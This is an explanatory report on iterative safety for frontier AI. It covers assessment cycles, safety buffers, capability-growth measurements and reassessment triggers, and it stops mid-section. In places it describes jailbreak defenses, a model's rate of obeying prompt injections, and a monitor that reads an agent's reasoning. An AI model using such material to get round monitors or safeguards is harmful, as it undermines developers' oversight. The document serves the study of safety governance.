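# Iterative AI safety when capability gains come quickly: measuring, mitigating and reassessing risk on shortening timescales

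## The assessment cycle and why calendar time matters

Iterative AI safety manages severe risks from AI through a repeated cycle. A developer measures what a new model can do, adds protections where the results show they are needed, lets more people use the model, and measures again. The approach concerns frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day) and severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Many developers have written the practice into a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links levels of ability to tests and protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

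An assessment cycle is one full round of measuring a model's risks, adding protections and measuring again. Its cycle time is the calendar time from the last check to working protections. The method works as long as each round finishes before the next large gain in ability, so a careful procedure that is adequate one year can be too slow the next if gains start coming faster.

### One pass through the cycle

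Google's Gemini models provide an example in two parts, each from a different model. The rules come from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which is built around a handful of "critical capability levels". These are Google's version of capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. For cyberattacks, the threshold is the point where a model gives attackers enough extra help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale.

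The round begins with tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists those used in one such cyber assessment: hacking exercises at undergraduate, graduate and professional level, plus eight challenges covering reconnaissance, building tools, using them, and staying hidden. A test run with little effort would make a model look safer than it is, so testers work on elicitation, using prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training to bring out the most the model can do.

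Google sets an alert threshold below the critical level, meant to give warning if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between the two is a safety buffer to allow for progress that happens before safeguards are ready. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party record of Google's disclosures, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has passed the alert threshold for cyber but has not reached the critical level.

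After such a finding, the framework requires Google to assess how close the model is to the critical level and to plan a response. The response usually consists of mitigations, or safeguards, which are measures that lower risk, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests, monitoring use, limiting access, or securing the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy). If the model turns out to be far from the critical level, Google may instead move the alert threshold.

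A later model, Gemini 4 Argon, is an example of how access widens. Google announced it on 30 September 2026. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company was withholding it from the public for the time being. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* describes the first users as selected cybersecurity partners, whom Google vets through a programme called Fairwind. Google also planned to offer the US government early access and to collect testers' comments before widening access further, according to the Slovenian report *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*.

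After about two weeks, Google opened Argon to paying subscribers and developers and improved its safeguards at the same time. The Italian site Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes three layers of defence against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its restrictions. One layer analyses the request and its context, another looks for dangerous inputs that seem harmless, and a third monitors the model's reasoning and ends the conversation if it turns harmful. In Google's own tests, Argon refused requests for attack code and for biological weapons, but it obeyed hostile instructions hidden in web pages, code or emails in 0.7% of cases. Even if the company's figures are accurate, the safeguards need more work. If each attempt had an independent 0.7% chance, an attacker with a hundred tries would succeed at least once about half the time.

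After release, Google monitors use, revises safeguards in response to incidents, and checks whether later versions have gained enough capability to overturn its earlier judgement. For a model that has reached a critical level, it also requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), independent assessors gave an earlier version of Google's policy 23% for its provisions on monitoring whether safeguards still work, and asked for a commitment to track this continuously.

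The two weeks between Argon's limited and general release are the part of the assessment cycle that outsiders can see. Testing starts earlier, and internal deployment, meaning use of the model inside the company that built it, may start earlier too. For misuse risks, Google requires itself to judge that deployment safeguards are adequate before external deployment, but not before internal deployment.

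### Why developers do not settle every safeguard in advance

Developers cannot specify and build all their safeguards at the start, because they cannot do this for abilities nobody has seen. Google says it cannot always anticipate which mitigations will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose specific measures only when a model reaches the relevant capability level. One of Argon's safeguards, for example, is a monitor that reads an AI agent's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works, and blocks violations before they happen. An engineer who had never watched a model act as an agent could hardly have designed that monitor, let alone tested it.

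It is easier to name a danger early than to learn early which defences work against it. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, which it says was well before any model approached the abilities the framework covers. More than two and a half years later, in August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a new model. The models needed to learn which defences work arrived only towards the end of that period.

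*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's April 2025 research plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. For many risks, they argue, it is sensible to release a technology in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it, because premature precautions can sacrifice benefits without preventing much harm. This approach is unsuitable for severe harms because the first incident may already be the catastrophe. For example, Manhattan Project scientists could not explode a bomb to find out whether it would ignite the atmosphere, so they had to exclude the possibility by theoretical analysis.

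But there is little evidence to guide precautions against an ability that does not yet exist, and researchers may spend years on a safeguard that turns out to be unworkable or unnecessary. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. They respond by working now on risks from abilities they can already foresee and deferring risks from more distant ones, such as a system editing its own weights, until there is more evidence. They argue that safeguards are much easier to design once researchers know how an ability arises.

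Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, took a similar view in a July 2026 essay. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the passage in which he expects "unknown issues that will only become clearer over time" and asks for the "time and space" to deal with them. That time matters because deferring a risk is reasonable only if the developer will notice it coming and still have time to act.

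### Google DeepMind's plan and Filan's objection

The plan follows the cycle. For misuse, Shah and colleagues propose to test whether a model could help cause severe harm, block bad actors' access to that ability if so, and then attack their own safeguards to see how far an adversary would get. For misalignment, where the model knowingly acts against its developer's intent, they propose to train it under good oversight and limit the damage if the training fails. They favour "anytime" measures, which a company could add to its current methods at short notice. The plan is linked to Google's safety work on Argon through Dragan and Popa, who co-wrote it and later presented the company's safety approach for that model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

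The team can defer risks because it assumes what it calls approximate continuity, meaning that general capability rises without large jumps relative to its inputs of computing power, data and research effort. Shah and colleagues consider the evidence for this assumption relatively robust. If they are right, tests on today's model provide useful information about the next one, and safeguards need to handle only the next several steps in capability, not arbitrarily powerful systems.

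By design, the assumption sets no limit on how fast capability can rise in calendar time. According to the same plan, AI systems could plausibly take over AI research and produce better AI systems, which would speed up the research again. Research effort could then multiply within a short time, and capability would rise rapidly even though it still rose smoothly relative to effort. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this would leave "very little calendar time in which to notice and react to issues".

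In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, a July 2025 episode of the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan pressed Albanie, one of the plan's authors, on this point. Filan described iteration as running an experiment, which takes a while, thinking about the result, and then working on a mitigation. As long as a human does these things, their pace is tied to calendar time, and smooth progress relative to research effort does not make the human faster.

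Albanie replied that the checks would follow capability, not the calendar. The developer has to measure its models' skill at AI research very carefully, since that skill drives the acceleration. An increment of progress may then take very little time, but the developer can still see it. Staff would keep projecting the safety buffer forward over a period in which they believe they can complete the tests and mitigations the next stage requires. As progress quickens, the checks move closer together. If the developer cannot complete a needed check or mitigation in the time available, it stops work.

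Albanie explained that the plan calls for a halt when no mitigation suits the timescale. A short timescale does not trigger a halt by itself, though he granted that in practice time might well be the limit.

As Filan restated the scheme, the developer has safeguards that it expects to hold for, say, the next doubling of research input, and once input has grown by a factor of 1.3, it works out the safeguards for the period after that doubling. Albanie agreed. At a steady rate of growth, input reaches 1.3 times its starting level after 38% of the doubling period, which leaves 62% for devising, building and testing the next safeguards. That is about sixteen weeks if input doubles every six months, and about 45 hours if it doubles every three days.

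Filan proposed a hypothetical in which milestones arrive every three days and Google DeepMind has people who can think of all the necessary mitigations in that time. If the interval then shrinks to a day and a half, even they cannot keep up, so he asked whether AI systems would have to do much of the work. Albanie said that they would in a fast-moving regime, and that the difficulty of setting this up would probably be one of the things that force a halt.

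How extreme is the example? Shah and colleagues discuss a simple growth model for the case where AI has fully automated AI research and the stock of computing power stays fixed:

dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^γ, with γ = λ − β + 1

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, c is the stock of computing power and θ is a constant. λ measures how strongly extra research effort raises the rate of progress, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder as efficiency rises. Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−γ) times as long as the one before, so the intervals shrink when γ is greater than 1, which means λ exceeds β. If Filan's milestones are doublings of A, a fall from three days to a day and a half corresponds to γ = 2. If the halving continued, all the intervals, including the first, would fit into six days.

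The evidence for such a pace is weak. The best data come from computer chess, where researchers estimated the ratio λ/β at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. A ratio below 1 means that the intervals lengthen. In the other fields they examined, the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model also leaves out the time and computing power that experiments use, which makes it overestimate speed, although holding computing power fixed has the opposite effect. Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway growth is plausible. Filan's figures are therefore best read as a stress test, and his objection doesn't depend on them. It applies as soon as the interval between milestones is shorter than the time people need for a round. If a round takes four months, that happens well before the intervals shrink to days.

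### The quantities that decide whether the plan works

The first factor is the size of each step, which is how much more a model can do than the last one the developer checked. Researchers measure this in several ways. One is effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms so that models trained by different methods can be compared. Another is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The doubling time of such a measure is the calendar time it takes to double, and it shows how fast models are advancing.

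The spacing of checks determines how much of that progress happens unobserved. A developer can test at fixed dates, at fixed increments of capability, or at stages of training, such as the end of a reinforcement learning run. Fixed dates are the easiest to write into a rule. Under Hassabis's proposal for a US standards body, described in Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, models would undergo reviews of up to 30 days before release, and the body would update its evaluations every quarter. At Filan's first pace, ten milestones would pass in those 30 days and about thirty in a quarter.

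Evaluation time runs from the start of a test to a result that people trust. It includes elicitation, because the result means little without it. Mitigation time then runs until someone has shown that a safeguard works. Capability elsewhere in the company may keep rising during both periods unless the developer halts development.

The safety buffer has to be large enough for the worst case, in which a model passes the alert threshold just after a check. It must then cover the progress made while the developer waits for the next check, runs the evaluation, and builds and verifies the safeguard. If progress doubles in speed and the buffer stays the same, the developer has half as long for all three.

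## How large each gain is and how quickly gains follow one another

How much progress a safety buffer has to cover depends on how much capability increases from one model to the next and how soon the next model comes. The developer needs a wider buffer if the increases are large, because no timetable of checks can catch a leap between two consecutive models. If the increases are small but come quickly, the developer can keep the same buffer and shorten each round of measurement, mitigation and reassessment.

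Google DeepMind's plan assumes approximate continuity, which concerns only how large each capability gain is relative to its inputs, not how soon it comes.

### How much surprise the plan can absorb

Shah and colleagues do not need progress to be perfectly predictable, as long as sudden improvements are not too large, too frequent or too general. An improvement is too large if it takes a model from complete failure at a task to reliable success in one jump. Moderate jumps worry them less because the harms they have in mind take complex plans, and an unreliable model will probably fail at some step. Surprises must also be rare enough for the developer to make an emergency effort in response to each one. If a model suddenly excels at one skill, the skills it still lacks will usually keep it from completing a real-world task, but a general jump removes that protection. The less predictable the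 gains, the wider the safety margin has to be, and Shah and colleagues concede that past some point the required margin would be infeasible.

Shah and colleagues expect surprises to stay within these limits partly because so many people are working on different subproblems of general capability at once. Where progress needs all the subproblems solved, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. Where one solution can replace another, overall progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, and such a sum rarely jumps. The historical evidence is mostly consistent with this. The plan cites a survey of past technologies by Grace and colleagues, who found several jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress, but not many given how extensively they searched. The reasoning may fail if a new paradigm replaces the current one, and Shah and colleagues accept that they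 would then have to rethink the plan.

### What scaling studies found up to 2024

The measurements behind the assumption come from models that are now several generations old. In the studies that Shah and colleagues review, Owen extrapolated scores on broad collections of tests across a tenfold rise in training compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of that model's compute. Ruan and colleagues found that eight benchmarks share a common component, which looks like general competence and rises smoothly over five orders of magnitude of compute.

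An error of 20 points is small enough to show that progress is orderly, but it makes planning difficult. Shah and colleagues cite a historical growth rate in training compute of fourfold per year, and at that rate a tenfold rise takes about twenty months. A developer that forecasts a score of 40% at the end of that period may get 60% instead. If its threshold is 50%, it cannot tell from the forecast whether it will need the safeguards.

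Performance on a single task is harder to predict than average performance across tasks. Researchers call an ability emergent when it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Shah and colleagues searched the literature on emergence for jumps from chance to above 90%, which would exceed their limit on the size of a gain, and found only a few. GPT-3 made one on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 made another on Hindsight Neglect, from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Both jumps came with about a tenfold or greater increase in training compute, a larger increase than most new models get. On most tasks with reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 points.

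Part of the suddenness comes from the scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of the possible sudden gains in one large benchmark involved multiple-choice or exact-match scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens (word fragments) long, errors are independent, and the scorer accepts the answer only if every token is right. A model that gets 70% of tokens right then scores about 3%, one that gets 90% right scores 35%, and one that gets 98% right scores 82%. Across these models, accuracy per token improves gradually, by a factor of 1.4 in total, while the score rises by a factor of almost thirty.

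But real harm can also depend on getting every step right. An attack that needs ten successful steps follows the same arithmetic as the ten-token answer, so a gradual rise in reliability can still bring a sudden rise in completed attacks. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people usually care about the all-or-nothing outcome, and that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after they know where the jump happened. A developer therefore gets advance warning only if it was already tracking the smooth measure.

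### A steady index and a sudden leap

Newer data are mixed. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Albanie and Shah, two of the people who proposed the assumption, also helped write the 2025 paper behind the index, which is one of the main tools for testing it. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, some 90% faster than before. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the best score rose from 150 in August 2025, with GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year. For scale, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, 4.8, are one point apart.

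Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looked very different, with scores rising by more than 60 percentage points in less than six months. The test consists of small game-like environments without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and people can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The foundation measured 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July. On 3 September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported 62.7% for Astra in its standard test setup, the figure comparable with the earlier scores.

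This leap was evidently not too general, because Astra's score on Epoch's index lies close to the trend. Whether it was too large depends on the setup. In the standard setup, the best score passed through 30% on its way to 62.7%, which is still short of reliable success. But on the same day the foundation also tested Astra with context-management features designed by OpenAI and measured 99.9%, so changing the software around the model raised the score by 37 points. Shah and colleagues had already pointed out that many studies of emergence keep this software fixed, which weakens the older evidence. If outsiders find a better way to elicit a released model's capabilities, its users suddenly gain abilities that nobody has safety-tested.

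The limit on frequency is the one in most doubt. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that models now take only months to saturate tests meant to stay hard for years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Some of this rise is a selection effect, because designers build new tests from tasks that current models cannot do, and scores that start at the floor can only rise. Still, if a developer's own tests for dangerous capabilities saturate this quickly, the developer will struggle to forecast when a model will reach a threshold.

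An average over many benchmarks is good evidence against a jump in everything at once, but a leap in one dangerous skill would hardly move it. ARC-AGI-3 can reveal a narrow leap but not a general one. Neither measure strictly tests approximate continuity, because outsiders do not know the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues note that even the training compute of models since 2024 is uncertain. The record scores on ARC-AGI-3 also come from different companies, so the steps between them may be larger or smaller than those between each developer's own models. So far the assumption of approximate continuity holds up for general capability, but it is much less reassuring about individual skills.

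### Why one measure has three doubling times

The most widely used evidence on the speed of gains is METR's time horizon, for which people quote doubling times of about seven months, about four months and 89 days. METR establishes how long skilled professionals need for a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then runs a model on the same tasks. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and the horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The doubling time comes from a trend through the horizons of successive models, and it depends heavily on where the trend begins.

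In January 2026, METR moved from its original suite of 170 tasks to one of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). The last column below converts the newer doubling times into growth over a four-month assessment cycle.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth of the horizon in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
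| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 1.5-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 1.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 2.6-fold |

The seven-month figure covers the whole period since GPT-2. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it combined their old estimates with the new ones. The 131-day trend begins with GPT-4 and has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. METR gives no interval for the 89-day trend, which is based on few data points because the new suite covers only eleven models that led the field at their release, and some of those date from before 2024.

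Part of the difference between the two suites comes from the tasks. On the new ones, METR's estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 but rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. In March it also corrected an error in its curve-fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The correction hardly changes the trend, because a 20% cut at the recent end removes only a third of a doubling and lengthens the doubling time from 89 days to perhaps 94. Neither the new tasks nor the error can explain the whole speed-up, since the trend on the original suite also steepens when it is measured from a later starting date.

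Later estimates cluster around four months. Anthropic's June essay gives "roughly every four months", and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's stricter 80% horizon. Both are close to the 131-day trend. The seven-month figure averages in years when progress was slower, so a safety team would do well to plan on four months and check that its schedule would still work at 89 days.

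We can't tell from the same data whether the doubling time is still shrinking. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a steady exponential fits much better than a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a finite date. But METR made that comparison on models up to March 2025, which leaves out most models from the recent period of fast growth. METR also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it last added a model to its tracker in May 2026, so the tracker would not have shown even a doubling of the pace over the summer.

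### What happens when AI does the research

A trend line has no room for feedback. The growth model that Shah and colleagues use does, and it begins with a standard equation from the economics of research:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency A. I is research input and, as before, λ is the returns to extra effort and β is the rising difficulty. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power c, research input becomes cA, because doubling software efficiency allows twice as many AI researchers to run on the same chips. Substituting cA for I gives the earlier equation for automated research, in which the growth rate varies with A^(λ−β).

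If the returns ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1, progress accelerates until A reaches infinity after a time of 1/((λ−β)·g), where g is the initial growth rate. No real system would get that far, but the formula shows that r determines only whether progress accelerates, not how quickly. For example, r is 2 both when λ = 1 and β = 0.5 and when λ = 0.1 and β = 0.05. If efficiency triples in a year at the initial rate, A reaches infinity in less than two years in the first case and in eighteen years in the second.

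The computer-chess estimate is 0.83, with a 95% range of about 0.54 to 1.12, so progress seems more likely to slow than to accelerate, though the range includes both. If the true value were 0.83 and β were 1, a value chosen for illustration, each doubling would take about an eighth longer than the last.

The larger problem is the model's omission of experiments, which need computing power of their own. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent only 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and 90% on experiments. Suppose that research input is a mixture in which thinking has weight s and experiments have weight 1−s:

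I = (cA)^s · E^(1−s)

If the compute for experiments, E, stays fixed, the growth rate varies with A^(sλ−β), and acceleration requires r to exceed 1/s. With equal weights, r would have to exceed 2, which is far from the chess estimate. If thinking cannot replace experiments at all, extra AI researchers just wait for the same chips. Better algorithms might also make each experiment need less compute, which would make acceleration easier. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far thinking can replace experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

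Training compute can be a bottleneck too. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham's team builds on, found that algorithmic progress has helped mostly at large scale. In an extreme version of this, capability equals min(A,T)·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed, capability can't exceed T² however good the algorithms become.

Bottlenecks may make an acceleration short-lived. If a training process has two parts that each use half the computing power, and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Even one doubling would be serious for a safety team. When effective compute grows ninefold a year, it doubles every 115 days, so a sudden doubling would bring forward almost four months of progress, about one assessment cycle.

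Cunningham and colleagues also think acceleration is more likely to come first in tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as software and mathematics, than across the whole economy. Such narrow acceleration could still push a model past a capability threshold, since cyberattacks depend heavily on software skills.

### Are the feedback loops strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback directly. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no outside growth in human labour or computing power, which happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1. The first is the return to research, which they estimate as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They set it to 1 because both have roughly tripled every year. The second is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. They use Epoch's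 data to put this at 6.5 index points for every 2.7-fold rise in effective compute. The third is how much each index point adds to research productivity, which must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the product to exceed 1.

Their rough figure for the actual gain is 9% per point, which is a fourfold rise compounded over 16 points. That rise comes from a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview model, in which Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold uplift from Claude, whereas studies from early 2025 had found no conclusive benefit. The 16 points are the difference in score between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of early 2025. The authors think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so the true figure should be lower. They conclude from this evidence that there is no self-sustaining acceleration at present, though the feedback seems to be strengthening.

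The conclusion is sensitive to the numbers. An average over 16 points hides the recent rate, and if the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine, the gain per point over those nine would already be at the threshold. The threshold also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of tenfold a year for the entire training process. Using that instead of a tripling lowers the required gain from 15% to about 7% per point, so the average gain of 9% would be enough. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold and algorithms are not keeping up, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

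### Anthropic's test for doubled progress

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a formal test for such an acceleration. Its threshold for automated research is met under either of two conditions. The first is that models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to see or expect a doubling in the rate of progress in overall capability, compared with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must point to still greater acceleration.

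Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain in effective compute. A year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Over a four-month cycle, effective compute would grow 4.3-fold instead of 2.1-fold. Anthropic adds that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, since doubling an input need not double the output.

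At an estimated 6.5 points on Epoch's index per 2.7-fold rise, a ninefold gain in a year corresponds to 14 points, which is close to the actual trend, and an 81-fold gain to 29. The recent pace of 16 points a year is far below 29. The index also shows why the test includes a condition about causes. Progress sped up by 90%, nearly a doubling, after April 2024, and the speed-up began when AI was contributing little to AI research. But causes are hard to separate in a company that adds staff, chips and AI agents in the same year.

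Anthropic's published position is that the doubling has not happened, though it has become less confident of this. Its February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, citing the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that the argument did not account for how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

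Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August the company had acknowledged signs of acceleration. It still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to the blog review *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Anthropic considers its research significantly faster with AI, though not yet twice as fast. If that is right, it strengthens the case against a self-sustaining acceleration, because a speed-up of less than twofold over the same 16 index points is less than 4.5% per point, below even the 7% threshold.

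The September figures look more dramatic. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Claude worked fully autonomously in none of the areas measured. The figures come from a prototype index, which according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Anthropic compiled from Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic says in its own post that its models did the rating. Even if the ratings are accurate, they measure who does the work, not how fast capability rises. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks while the speed of progress still depends on the remaining work or the wait for computing power.

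The case that progress has doubled is therefore weak. It is harder to say how soon anyone would notice if it did. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Even a good public measure would be slow to show a change. If the pace doubled tomorrow, Epoch's index would be only about five points above its trend four months later. New models arrive at irregular intervals and improve by uneven amounts, so observers might well attribute those five points to one unusually strong release. By then the developer would have completed a whole assessment cycle on the old timetable.

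## What triggers a new risk assessment

A developer can avoid a late assessment by using a trigger other than its old timetable. Companies have tied assessments to growth in a model's inputs, to the calendar, to events such as releases or accidents, and to continuous monitoring during training. Most frameworks now combine several of these triggers because each has gaps. If a company tests only before releases, it may never examine a model it keeps for its own staff. Testing only every six months would cover that model, but possibly half a year late.

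### Growth in effective compute

The first frameworks used growth in effective compute to decide when to test models. Under approximate continuity, multiplying inputs by a given factor should bring a similar gain in capability however quickly the inputs grow. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold rise and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished base model. Anthropic chose a fourfold rise, with a maximum interval of three months that it later extended to six.

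The fourfold rule lasted through Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Staff first assessed whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last comprehensively tested model. A model met that standard if automated tests in risky domains showed a fourfold rise in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Comprehensive testing and a decision were then supposed to follow, ideally within about a month. A model below the standard needed no further tests, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, could order them anyway.

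Effective compute in this rule measures how well a pretrained model performs. A rise by a factor of K means that the model does as well on the relevant tasks as the baseline model would have with K times the training compute. This measure excludes gains from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and access to tools, which come after pretraining. Anthropic had no good way to measure how much those later stages add, so it tracked them by time, in months.

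### How often a compute trigger fires

Suppose effective compute grows g-fold a year. After t months it has grown by a factor of g^(t/12), and a k-fold trigger fires when that factor reaches k. Solving for t gives the interval in months:

t = 12 · ln k / ln g

The table applies this calculation to Anthropic's figures for a normal year and for a year at double the rate of progress. The last two rows instead show how much growth occurs between checks on fixed dates.

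| | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold trigger fires every | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Fourfold trigger fires every | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Sixfold trigger fires every | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Growth between checks three months apart | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| Growth between checks six months apart | 3-fold | 9-fold |

If AI progress becomes twice as fast, a developer that reassesses risk after a set increase in compute will do so twice as often, and the amount of progress between assessments will stay the same. If the developer reassesses on fixed dates instead, the factor by which compute grows between assessments will be squared.

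Anthropic's rules called for a new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months, whichever came first. Effective compute would have to grow more than 16-fold a year (4 × 4) to rise fourfold in less than six months. Under the original three-month limit, it would have had to grow more than 256-fold. At ninefold annual growth, the time limit would therefore nearly always come first, and the fourfold rule was a safeguard in case growth accelerated.

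Anthropic dropped that safeguard in February 2026, when the acceleration had probably begun. METR later spent eleven weeks investigating how the company uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. This result is much stronger evidence of a doubling than the staff surveys and work ratings available in September.

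If the earlier pace corresponds to ninefold annual growth in effective compute, and scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, the new pace corresponds to about 65-fold annual growth. A fourfold trigger would then fire every four months. Even at the low end of METR's range, it would fire after about five months, before the six-month backstop.

The formula is based on smooth growth, but companies train models in separate runs. If a new base model has six times the effective compute of the last one, a single run passes both the twofold and fourfold marks. The developer learns when the run passed each mark only if it tests the model partway through.

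### Why compute triggers fell out of use

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls the February version a comprehensive rewrite but gives no reason for dropping the fourfold rule. Anthropic had documented difficulties in earlier versions. In version 2.2, it called effective compute a fairly new concept and said how to measure it was an open research question. When it loosened other testing rules in 2024, Anthropic explained that new research can make specific methods outdated. It now reasons similarly about its thresholds, saying it cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one.

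Raw training compute is a more seriously flawed trigger, because models can improve a great deal without more of it. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) noted that leading scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year. It attributed this and similar gains largely to better training methods for reasoning, not larger training runs. The Indian Express reports that METR is likewise confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. A trigger based only on compute would have prompted new assessments at the same rate as before the acceleration.

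These findings are less damaging to effective compute. METR detected the acceleration using Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a company could base its trigger on a similar index. A fourfold rise in effective compute corresponds to about nine points on the index at the conversion rate Cunningham and colleagues use. Unlike the old pretraining measure, such an index can include gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Because it averages many skills, it could supplement tests for specific dangers but not replace them.

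The law still uses compute thresholds to decide which models its rules cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, uses these thresholds to set its scope, but the company's own safety framework does not.

### What fixed dates catch

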